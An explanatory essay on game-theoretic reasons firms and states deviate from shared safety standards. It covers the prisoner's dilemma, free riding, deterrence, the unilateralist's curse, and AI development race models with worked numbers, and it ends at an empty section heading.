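# Why actors deviate from a shared safety standard, and what keeps such a standard stable

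## What it means to deviate from a shared safety standard

A shared safety standard is a level or rule of precaution that several actors have agreed to. For example, governments agree to limit a pollutant, power companies agree on how to run a nuclear plant, and AI companies promise to run certain tests before they train or release a new system. Such a standard protects everyone an accident would hurt, including people outside the agreement. But precautions take time and money, which each party must spend itself, while all of them share the protection. Each party may therefore have a reason to deviate, which means taking less care than the standard was meant to ensure. Economists, political scientists and philosophers treat this as a problem of collective action, and much of their reasoning uses game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

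### Two firms and one precaution

Suppose two firms make competing products and have agreed to test each new product for three months before selling it. If both test, each earns 3 million dollars a year. A firm that skips the test while its rival waits gets to market first and earns 5 million, and the rival earns nothing. If both skip it, neither gets a lead, accidents reduce sales, and each earns 1 million.

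Each firm earns more by skipping the test, whatever the other does: 5 million instead of 3 if the rival tests, and 1 million instead of 0 if it doesn't. Both firms can work this out, so both skip the test and earn 1 million each instead of 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form at the Rand Corporation in 1950, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma*, and the mathematician Albert Tucker named it with a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess against each other. The standard labels for the payoffs are T for the temptation to defect alone, R for the reward when both cooperate, P for the punishment when both defect, and S for the "sucker" who cooperates alone. A game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, here 5 > 3 > 1 > 0. Its only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from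 which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone) is for both firms to skip the test. Trust doesn't change this, because a firm that is certain its rival will test still earns more by skipping.

Suppose instead that customers find out which firm skipped the test and many of them stay away, so that the lone skipper earns 2 million instead of 5. Each firm now earns more by testing if its rival tests (3 million against 2), but still earns more by skipping if its rival skips (1 million against 0). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both firms test and one where both skip the test.

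| Profit in millions (firm A, firm B) | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both test | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A tests, B skips | 0, 5 | 0, 2 |
| A skips, B tests | 5, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both skip | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the stag hunt everything turns on what each firm expects of the other, and Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, put that expectation into an inequality. Let p be the chance, in firm A's view, that firm B will test. Firm A should test if

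p × (both test) + (1 − p) × (A tests alone) > p × (A skips alone) + (1 − p) × (both skip).

With the stag hunt's numbers, this becomes 3p > 2p + (1 − p), so for testing to be worthwhile, firm A must believe B is more likely than not to test. If testing alone meant a loss of 3 million instead of a year without profit, the threshold would rise from 50% to 80%. With the prisoner's dilemma's numbers, no value of p satisfies the inequality.

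Writing at OpenAI about competition between AI companies, Askell and her co-authors derived five aids to cooperation from this formula: confidence that the others will cooperate, a large gain when everyone does, a small loss for whoever cooperates alone, a small gain for whoever defects alone, and a bad outcome when everyone defects. Liability law affects the last two by making it less profitable to skip the test, whether or not the rival skips it too. Enough liability makes the left-hand column of the table resemble the right-hand one.

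So far the firms have agreed on what the test should be. Suppose instead that buyers trust only a safety label that both firms use, and that each firm has built its laboratory around a different test method. If both adopt A's method, A earns 3 million and B earns 2 million. If both adopt B's, those earnings are reversed, and if they adopt no common method, each earns 1 million. This game is traditionally called the battle of the sexes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* finds it in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state, where everyone does better under some sovereign than under none, but different sovereigns suit different citizens, and a war over the choice can leave them with no state at all. Neither firm gains by cheating once they have settled on a method. If they have settled on A's, for example, B's earnings would fall from 2 million to 1 million if it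 walked away. But B would still prefer a different rule and may stall or lobby to get one, at the risk that the firms end up with no rule.

### Who bears the harm

A member free rides when it benefits from the safety that others provide without contributing itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is tempting when the member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, it would lose more by contributing than it would gain, and its choice has little influence on theirs.

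In a group of N equal actors, each can pay c for a precaution. An actor that drops the precaution saves c but causes harm H, which falls evenly on all N actors. Its own share of the harm is H/N, so it drops the precaution whenever c is greater than H/N. The group loses from that choice whenever c is less than H. A shared standard is useful when c is between H/N and H.

Suppose ten factories draw their water from the same lake. A filter costs each factory $2 million a year. Without one, a factory's waste does $5 million of damage a year, split evenly among the ten. A factory that goes without a filter saves $2 million and suffers $500,000 of its own damage, so it gains $1.5 million a year, while the other nine lose $4.5 million between them. If all ten go without, each saves $2 million but suffers $5 million of damage, which leaves it $3 million a year worse off than if they all filtered.

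If there had been only two factories, each would have borne 2.5 million of the damage it caused and bought the filter without any agreement. David Hume argued in his *Treatise* of 1739–40 that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people can't, he thought, because each looks for a pretext to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Retaliation is also harder in a large group. In a trade between two people, either can refuse to go on if the other cheats. In a large group, as an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* points out, the members who still contribute can't punish the free riders by stopping too without damaging their own interests. This difficulty also limits how many countries a treaty can hold together.

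All this assumes that the actors together bear all the harm, and often they don't. If four fifths of the damage to the lake falls on fishing villages along the shore, each factory bears only $100,000 of the damage from any one factory's waste. When all ten go without filters, each bears $1 million a year, which is still less than the $2 million a filter costs. The factories as a group are better off polluting, so they don't face a dilemma, and an agreement among the ten of them won't protect the villages.

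Askell and colleagues expect much of the harm from AI systems to be of this sort. For example, a biased tool for assessing defendants before trial hurts the people accused of crimes more than the authorities that buy it. They add that a company can lose no more than it is able to pay, so it may give too little weight to rare and catastrophic failures. Climate change has the same structure across generations. Nations that persist through time face a free rider problem, because they would all end up worse off without limits on emissions. But the old and rich people alive today mostly pass the harm on to the young and the future poor, and would not themselves gain from restraint. If only those who cause a harm negotiate the standard, they can be expected to agree on the level of care that suits them, which may be well below what suits everyone else.

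### When keeping the rule pays

The firms in the prisoner's dilemma above meet only once, but real competitors meet repeatedly, so a firm that skips the test this year has to face its rival's response next year. The harshest response is what game theorists call the grim strategy. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* gives a version in which a player cooperates until someone defects, then defects forever.

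Let δ (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. Against a rival that follows the grim strategy, a firm that always complies gets R every year, which is worth R/(1 − δ) today. A firm that breaks the agreement gets T once and P in every later year, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Compliance is at least as good as breaking if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

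For the two firms, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. (*Supergames*, another textbook chapter, derives the same threshold for two firms tempted to undercut each other's prices.) If a firm that skipped the test alone could earn 9 million instead of 5 million, the threshold would be three quarters. The threshold also rises when a breach takes longer to detect. A firm that can skip the test for two years before its rival notices collects T twice, so δ² must reach one half, which requires a δ of about 0.71.

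The weight a firm puts on the future, δ, is its patience multiplied by the chance of another round. If a firm values next year's money at 90% of this year's and is sure of another round, its δ is 0.9, well above the level needed to keep the agreement. If the same firm sees a 50% chance that this year's product will decide the market permanently, its δ drops to 0.45 and the agreement fails. Askell and colleagues worry that very rapid AI progress could make development more like a single round than a series of them, which would reduce companies' incentive to cooperate.

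Cooperation is even harder to sustain when both firms know which round is the last. Neither has any future cooperation to lose in that round, so both skip the test. That leaves nothing to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The university handout *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* shows that both players defect at every stage. It also notes that permanent defection by both players is an equilibrium even in a game without an end, so a high δ makes compliance possible but doesn't guarantee it. Permanent retaliation also depends on everyone recognising a breach. In practice it may be unclear whether a company is keeping its agreement, and a company may spend too little on safety without realising it. Askell and colleagues therefore see value in some forgiveness, which can stop one misread action from causing lasting distrust on both sides.

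An inspector with the power to punish can take the place of the angry rival. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence if its expected utility is higher than the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. He wrote the expected utility of an offence as

p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y),

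where Y is the income from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the value that the offender puts on a given income. For an actor that is indifferent to risk, the condition for keeping a rule becomes very simple: the gain from breaking it must be smaller than p times f.

Each factory on the lake gains 1.5 million a year by going without a filter. If an inspector catches one offender in ten and the fine is 10 million, the expected penalty is 1 million, so the factory doesn't buy one. Doubling either the fine or the chance of being caught raises the expected penalty to 2 million, and the factory buys the filter.

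Only the product of the two matters to this kind of offender, and catching people costs more than fining them. Becker therefore concluded that the cheapest policy would combine a tiny chance of conviction with an enormous fine. But a factory worth 10 million cannot pay a fine of 20 million, so the inspector has to catch more than 15% of offenders to deter it. Becker also reported a common view among people with judicial experience that offenders respond more to the likelihood of punishment than to its severity. In his framework, that would mean that offenders like risk, and that doubling the fine would deter them less than adding a second inspector.

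### Ways to deviate, and reasons for it

An actor can deviate from a shared safety standard in four ways. It can stay out, as when an eleventh factory declines to sign the agreement but draws the clean water that the other ten have paid for. It can sign and then break the rule, which is the plainest kind of deviation, by skipping a test, leaving out a filter, or switching the filter off at night. It can game the measure by passing a safety test without being as safe as a pass would suggest, as a factory does when it runs its filter only on the days when the inspector takes samples. And it can move the standard by changing its requirements to better fit the actor's own values or interests, as a factory does when it persuades the others to limit the one chemical it doesn't use.

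Becker's condition works well for companies that break a standard, but rather badly for other kinds of deviation. A fine for breach doesn't apply to a factory that never signed up to the standard. Gaming the standard pushes the chance of being caught towards zero, and then no fine a company could pay is large enough to deter it. A company that has changed the standard can then comply with it fully and avoid the fine.

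Besides profit, a firm may deviate because it fears a rival. In the stag hunt, fear is the only reason to deviate. A firm that would gladly test skips the test because it expects the other firm to skip it. The fear grows if the rival's success would be bad in itself, apart from the lost sales. Researchers who model races call this enmity, and Askell and colleagues expect more of it to make cooperation harder. They add in a footnote that a company might release its own winning system even if it judges that system to be worse than no system at all, because it thinks the rival's would be worse still.

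An actor may also deviate because it believes its own values should prevail. It may care little about money and accept that its rival is competent and careful, but it objects to what the rival would do with success, or to the values written into the shared standard. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting another project that came close to building general AI first, but only if that project was "value-aligned" as well as "safety-conscious".

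Askell and her co-authors treat the pure pursuit of profit as a kind of worst case because they think a company's other motives, such as the wish to benefit people, will rarely push against responsible development. That seems too hopeful, and it fits poorly with their own footnote. A company that believes its rival would misuse a technology has an unselfish reason to cut its own tests short.

### Honest disagreement about the risk

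Even actors with the same unselfish aims will deviate if they disagree about how large the risk is. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine a group in which any member can take some step alone, but will do so only if they believe it serves the common good. Every member makes some error in estimating the step's value, some too high and some too low. A harmful step will therefore be taken if just one member overestimates its value badly enough.

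In their model, the true value of the step is V, and each of N actors sees V plus a random error. If p is the probability that a given actor mistakes a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of the N does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose that V is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single actor then mistakes the step for a good one about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one actor goes ahead is about one half with four actors and 82% with ten. This happens even though no actor in the model is selfish or biased towards optimism. The highest estimate determines whether the step is taken, and it tends to be further above the truth in larger groups, even though the average estimate becomes more reliable.

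Dropping a precaution can be a step of this kind. If ten laboratories have agreed not to run a dangerous experiment, the laboratory that thinks the experiment least dangerous decides whether anyone runs it. The paper gives the historical example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others there could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but they went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

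The unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. If a treaty takes effect only when every signatory ratifies it, the actor with the lowest opinion of the treaty can stop it. A group that wants a safety standard can therefore be blocked by one member who doubts the standard's worth. Once the standard is in force, the group can still lose it if one member thinks the danger is small and deviates.

Bostrom and colleagues propose that actors in this position should hold back just enough to cancel the effect. They can do this by requiring a higher estimate before acting. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common and the errors are as above, the best threshold is 0.54 for a group of two and 1 for a group of four, whereas a lone actor could go ahead on any estimate above zero. Actors can also share their evidence, or vote and abide by the result. American microbiologists did something close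 to this in 1974, when they stopped work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until the Asilomar Conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

The online essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* criticises the proposal, making much of the paper's own concession that a rule of deferring to the group might well have done more harm than good historically, since much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries opposed. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have kept quiet if he had polled the others with access to them. Bostrom and his co-authors answer that successes may be easier to remember than failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so that the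 curse happened to correct for it. The historical record also deserves less weight where safety is at stake, because it contains only gambles that civilisation survived and offers little evidence about a step whose failure nobody could undo.

Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, disputes the common reading of the curse as a flaw in collective action that affects any group of agents. The original paper is consistent with this objection, since sufficiently rational actors can avoid the curse without talking to one another if they allow for the fact that their own estimate matters only when it is the highest. It is unclear how many companies or governments reason this way about their own optimism.

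The other parties to a standard can't tell from outside whether a firm skips a test because it sincerely believes the danger is low or because it wants the money. A firm that wants the money has every reason to announce a low estimate of the danger, and its rivals hear only the announcement. Sharing test data may persuade a firm that was honestly mistaken, but it won't deter one that knew the danger all along. To deter that firm, the others need a penalty or a credible threat to stop testing too.

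## A race in which safety is traded for whose values prevail

A firm can threaten to retaliate later only if the competition will continue. In some contests the first to finish wins permanently, and the losers have nothing left to withhold. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models such a race between teams that all want to build the first very powerful AI system and can get there sooner by taking fewer precautions. The paper was first a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Several later models build on it.

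The race has no shared standard and nobody to enforce one, so it shows the level of care that teams settle on when they follow only their own interests. A standard has to improve on that level. The race also shows how much enmity between the teams adds to the danger.

### The rules of the race

The model has n teams. Each has a capability c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ (mu). Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its system first. That system works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster that ruins the prize for everyone.

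A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster 0, and a rival's success 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The model is the same whether the team dislikes a rival's success because it would lose profits or because it believes the rival would put the wrong values into the system.

The size of μ determines how much a team can gain by taking fewer precautions. If μ is 10, two teams' capabilities usually lie several points apart, and dropping every precaution adds only one point to a score. If μ is 0.1, capability hardly matters and the least careful team nearly always wins.

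The idea that taking more care slows developers down is an assumption, but a reasonable one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, for example, a company that delays a release for extra testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

### How much safety the teams give up

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

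All teams then face the same choice. If they all choose the same safety s, each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon). Its score rises by ε, which raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, because capabilities lie evenly along a range of length μ. Winning is worth s to the team and losing is worth s(1 − e), so the difference between them is se. The expected gain from the cut is therefore

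ε × se/μ.

But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its system is now less safe by ε. The expected cost of the cut is

ε × 1/n.

The team keeps cutting while the gain is larger than the cost. They are equal at

s = μ/(en),

and this is the equilibrium whenever μ is smaller than en. If μ is en or more, a cut doesn't pay even at full safety, and every team chooses s = 1. The risk of disaster is 1 − s.

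Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start from full safety. A team that cuts safety by one percentage point gains one point from its higher chance of winning and loses only half a point from the added risk of disaster, because it wins only half the time. Both teams therefore cut. As safety falls, a win is less likely to end in success, so improving the chance of winning is worth less. At s = 0.5 the gain has also shrunk to half a point, and the teams stop there, with a 50% risk of disaster. With five teams the risk is 80%, because each team has only a one in five chance of winning and so loses less by making a win more dangerous.

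If the two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, the risk drops to zero. But 0.5 is right at the threshold, and at 0.6 the risk is 17%.

The teams are in much the same position as the two firms that skipped their tests. With two teams and e = 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25 in equilibrium. A standard of full safety would raise this to 0.5 if both teams followed it, but each would still gain by breaking it.

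### The exchange rate between risk and values

The payoffs also imply a rate at which a team will trade safety for getting its own way. What follows is a derivation from the model, not one of the paper's own results. A team's own win at safety s′ is worth s′ to it, and a rival's win at safety s is worth s(1 − e). The team therefore prefers its own win whenever

s′ > s(1 − e).

Suppose a rival would succeed with probability 0.95, and e is 0.3, meaning the team considers the rival's success 70% as good as its own. This is only mild hostility, but it lowers the threshold to 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665. The team would therefore rather win with a disaster risk of up to 33.5% than let the rival win with a risk of 5%.

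| Enmity e | Highest disaster risk a team accepts to win, if the rival's risk is 5% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 14.5% |
| 0.3 | 33.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.5% |
| 1 | anything short of certain disaster |

In a more recent model, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), governments choose between pausing and racing, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. At the exchange rate above, a government with an enmity of just over 0.15 would prefer winning at that risk to a rival succeeding with no risk.

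A team's enmity, e, is the difference in value it sees between its own success and its rival's, divided by the difference between its own success and a disaster. The worse the team thinks a disaster would be, the lower its enmity. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, its rival's at 70 and a disaster at 0. Its enmity is 30/100, or 0.3. If it comes to believe that a disaster would be far worse, say −200, e falls to 30/300, or 0.1. The team then accepts a risk of 14.5% instead of 33.5%, although it likes its rival no better. But a team counts only the harm it cares about, so if most of the damage would fall on outsiders it ignores, its enmity stays high and it accepts more risk than they would.

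In the race itself, each team can only shift the odds of who wins. But once the teams can see each other's capabilities, the rate at which they would trade safety for a better chance that their own values prevail directly limits how careful the leader can be.

### What teams learn about each other

Let everyone know everyone's capability, and let the leader be ahead of the second team by Δ (delta). If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − Δ. It prefers to lose if s(1 − e) is at least s − Δ, which means that s is no more than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

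s = Δ/e,

or full safety if its lead is e or more. Any higher level would give the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.25, the leader can afford 80% safety. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, it can afford 20%. The average lead between two teams is one third when μ = 1, so at e = 1 the average risk of disaster is 66.7%, compared with 50% when nobody knew anything.

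In between these two cases, each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. Its equilibrium safety is then

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1),

with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the least care because they rarely win, so they have little to lose by making a win dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 1, the formula gives s = x/2. The strongest possible team chooses 50% safety, which is what every team chose in complete ignorance, and all weaker teams choose less. Strong teams can't relax, because the weak teams' corner-cutting squeezes all the scores into a range half as long, and a given cut in safety now overtakes twice as many possible rivals. The risk of disaster is

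1 − μn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)]

as long as μ is below en − e + 1. For these two teams it is again 66.7%. The table gives the risks that follow from the paper's formulas for several races.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 80% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
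| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |

Armstrong and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Complete ignorance is the safest state, but if teams already know their own capabilities, learning about the others' sometimes makes the race safer, as in the third row. When enmity is low, even a modest lead lets the leader take full precautions. When capability matters a lot, as in the fourth row, secrecy is safer. If capabilities are secret, a careless winner must be weak, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. If capabilities are public, the leader skimps on safety whenever one rival is close behind, which happens more often than all the teams being weak.

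Adding teams raises the risk when capabilities are all unknown or all public, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, with e = 0.5 and μ = 1, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 55.6% to 72.2%. At μ = 5, it lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because a weak and careless team seldom beats four others.

The model deals with information about how capable the teams are, while an agreement on safety depends on information about how careful they are, so none of this is an argument against inspecting precautions. It also doesn't apply to sharing the technology itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), for example, laboratories that immediately publish every finding slow down because none of them can get ahead.

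### Adding luck

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins, so a tiny cut in safety can decide a close race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave luck a role. Two states compete, and if k is a state's capability minus its safety, the chance that state 1 wins is

exp(m·k₁)/[exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)].

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m is 1 and 73% if m is 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

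States take more care when luck matters more, because cutting safety then does less to improve their chance of winning. In the paper's worked example, with an enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only if m is above 6, the value at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. In less decisive races, the states are safer knowing each other's capabilities. The 2013 paper's "curse of too much information" therefore holds mainly when progress is predictable and a small lead nearly settles the race. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge at every value of m.

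Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with Cold War history. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their stock of long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States sped up. By 1961, when it learned the truth, it had 40 such missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a state taking risks because it wrongly thought it was behind. They cite the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957 as an example of a close, public race. The United States launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases show governments hurrying, but not how much safety they gave up by doing so.

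The atomic bomb is a better example. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. Once the Americans could forecast when they would have a bomb, they spent heavily and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which his colleagues showed was improbable. Fear of Germany can't explain all of it. The paper itself cites Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

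### Sharing the prize

Since enmity drives the risk, one remedy is to make losing the race less bad. In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, under which AI companies promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the 2013 race model.

The winner gives away a share τ (tau) of the prize. Let d measure how little the firms value the donation, from 0 if it is as good as keeping the money to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. The firms then race as if their enmity were

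e × (1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

With e at 0.5, a pledge of half the prize and d at 0.2, this comes to 0.28. The winner and losers benefit equally from the donated part, so they compete only over the rest.

If the firms pledge everything, the effective enmity is zero and they all take full precautions. In the paper's main example, with two firms, e = 0.5, μ = 2 and public capabilities, the risk without a clause is 23% and each firm's expected payoff is 0.58. With a full pledge, the risk is zero and each firm gets 1 − d, so both gain if d is below about 0.4. The case for signing is stronger in more dangerous races. By the same formula, at e = 1 and μ = 1, two firms are better off under a full pledge for any d below 0.83, so they would give the whole prize even to causes they barely prefer to a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so no firm can benefit from the safety created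 by the others' pledges without making its own.

Whether the firms would keep the promise is less certain. Bova and colleagues argue that firms rarely want to leave once they have learned their positions, since the leader in a close race still needs the clause to be able to take precautions. But their own case-by-case analysis shows that a leader whose lead is larger than e can already win with full safety, so the clause only makes it worse off. In their main example, the formulas imply that such a leader emerges 56% of the time. A firm that has already won has even more reason to break the promise, and O'Keefe and colleagues worried that it might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

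The clause also works better when firms compete for money than when they compete over whose values prevail, because it assumes a prize that they can divide. If a firm fears what its rival would do with the technology, a donation helps only when both firms regard the recipients as worthwhile. At d = 1 the effective enmity is again e, whatever share the firms pledge.

### Loosening the other assumptions

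The 2013 model gives every team the same enmity. The reasoning for public capabilities also holds when enmity differs between teams, and then only the second team's enmity limits the leader's safety. A leader with a lead of 0.2 and no ill will towards anyone can maintain 80% safety if its rival's enmity is 0.25, but only 20% if its rival's enmity is 1. A well-meaning team may therefore take large risks because its rival is hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues find something similar when states differ in how much they mind a disaster. A democracy that minds a disaster a great deal takes less care against an autocracy that cuts corners on safety than against another democracy.

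Armstrong and his co-authors exclude enmities above 1 from their model. A team with an enmity above 1 would prefer a certain disaster to its rival's safe success, so it would have no reason to keep the rival's project safe and might even want to sabotage it. When enmity is below 1, every team wants to avoid disaster, and an agreement can build on that shared interest.

The losers' precautions don't matter in the 2013 race. In reality, teams may run many dangerous tests before anyone wins, and a loser's test can go wrong too. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count, the race becomes more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1, μ = 1, no information and no luck, their formula gives 25% safety instead of 50% if both teams' precautions matter equally. Precautions still slow a team down as much, but they protect it only half as well, because the rest of its safety depends on its rival.

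All teams in the 2013 model choose their safety levels at the same moment, so none can influence the others with a promise. A calculation from the model's payoffs shows what changes if one team can bind itself to full safety before the other chooses. Again with two teams, and with e = 1, μ = 1 and no information, the other team's best reply is a safety of about 82%, compared with 50% when both choose at once. The committed team wins only one race in three, but its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and the overall risk of disaster falls from 50% to 12%. The promise has to be binding because, once the rival has settled on 82%, the committed team could raise its payoff to 0.43 by dropping its own safety to about 70%.

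Parties may also reach an agreement that needs no outside enforcer. In Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, the state that is behind agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries with it. This agreement can sometimes hold because both sides lose if it ends. When technological leadership is very valuable, whether the agreement can prevent a race depends on how far ahead the leader is.

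Waiting can also make a technology safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn how a new technology works. In each period, a state can deploy a powerful version it barely understands, deploy a weaker and safer one, or wait. If enmity is moderate, or the state that is behind isn't very capable, that state holds back unless it catches up. If enmity is high and it is close behind, it gambles on a risky version, and the danger falls if it catches up. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a tie is the most dangerous position. The results differ because states in the 2022 model learn over time. A state that has caught up has a fair chance of winning with a safer version, while one that is slightly behind may see no way to win except with a riskier one.

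The same model shows how safety research can increase the risk of disaster. Suppose two states use a version with a 2% risk of disaster and leave a more powerful one, with a 20% risk, unused. If engineers halve the risk of the powerful version, both states may switch to it, and each deployment then carries a 10% risk instead of 2%. Once the technology is safe enough that the states would deploy its most powerful version anyway, further improvements reduce the overall danger. A standard that limits which versions the states may use would prevent the switch, but one that only requires them to fund safety research might encourage it.

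In every race discussed so far, somebody ends up building the technology, and no team asks whether it would be better if nobody did. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) examines that question for firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though the expected value of reaching AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

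Merging firms is therefore one way to reduce the risk in this model, as it usually is in the 2013 one. Restricting their resources is less reliable. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical market size, and in a market with few firms they may improve safety. In this model, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer course can also lead its competitors to slow down, much as in the two-team calculation above.

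Their model could explain why some AI leaders warn of catastrophe and build the technology anyway. These leaders may sincerely want rules that bind everyone but see no benefit in stopping alone. The 2013 model suggests another explanation, that leaders who distrust a rival's values may be willing to race even at a risk they consider very high. A rule that stopped every firm would be enough for a firm that races only because others do, but a firm that wants its own values to prevail would also have to accept what the others might do with the technology once it was safe.

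## People and language models playing a development race

In the 2013 race model, each team sets its level of care once and can't react to the others. Real developers choose again with every product, and they can often see what their rivals did last time. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models such a race, with rules simple enough for people to play it for money.

### A race in many rounds

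Two players develop a technology that takes W rounds of safe work to finish. In each round, both simultaneously choose Safe or Unsafe. Safe costs a small amount and moves a player forward one step. Unsafe costs nothing and moves it s steps, where s > 1. The players split a modest benefit every round, and the first to finish wins a large prize, which they split if they tie. A player that chooses Unsafe may suffer a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. The chance of a setback is p for a player that always chose Unsafe, and half of p for one that did so half the time. Each player cares only about its own payoff.

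Suppose the prize is so large that the benefits along the way hardly matter. Two Safe players get half the prize each. Two Unsafe players also get half each, but they finish s times as fast and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. Per round of work, they do worse than the Safe pair when (1 − p)s is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

If Unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, both players are better off being careful once the risk is above 33%.

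That doesn't mean they will be careful. Han and colleagues assume that players tend to imitate whoever earns more, and calculate which behaviour spreads. A Safe player gets half the prize against another Safe player and nothing against an Unsafe one, who always finishes first. An Unsafe player gets the whole prize against a Safe one and half against its own kind, in both cases multiplied by (1 − p)s. For a player equally likely to meet either type, Safe pays more only if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s × 3/2, or

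p > 1 − 1/(3s).

At a speed of 1.5 this threshold is 78%. Above it, the risk alone makes players careful. Below 33%, both players do better by hurrying. Between 33% and 78%, both would do better by being careful but hurry anyway, and this is where a shared standard would help. The range widens when more players join, because a larger group is more likely to contain an Unsafe player, who then wins.

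Retaliation doesn't help in this race, although it can sustain an agreement between firms that meet repeatedly. A player that starts with Safe and then copies its rival's last move falls behind an Unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so it retaliates too late to save the prize. When Han and colleagues made the prize remote by extending the race to a million rounds, the benefits along the way mattered more than the prize, and careful players usually prevailed. In such a long race with a low risk of setbacks, players can be so careful that they reduce their own payoffs. The model counts only the players' payoffs, so it doesn't show whether outsiders would want them to hurry.

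### Sanctions, rewards and unequal players

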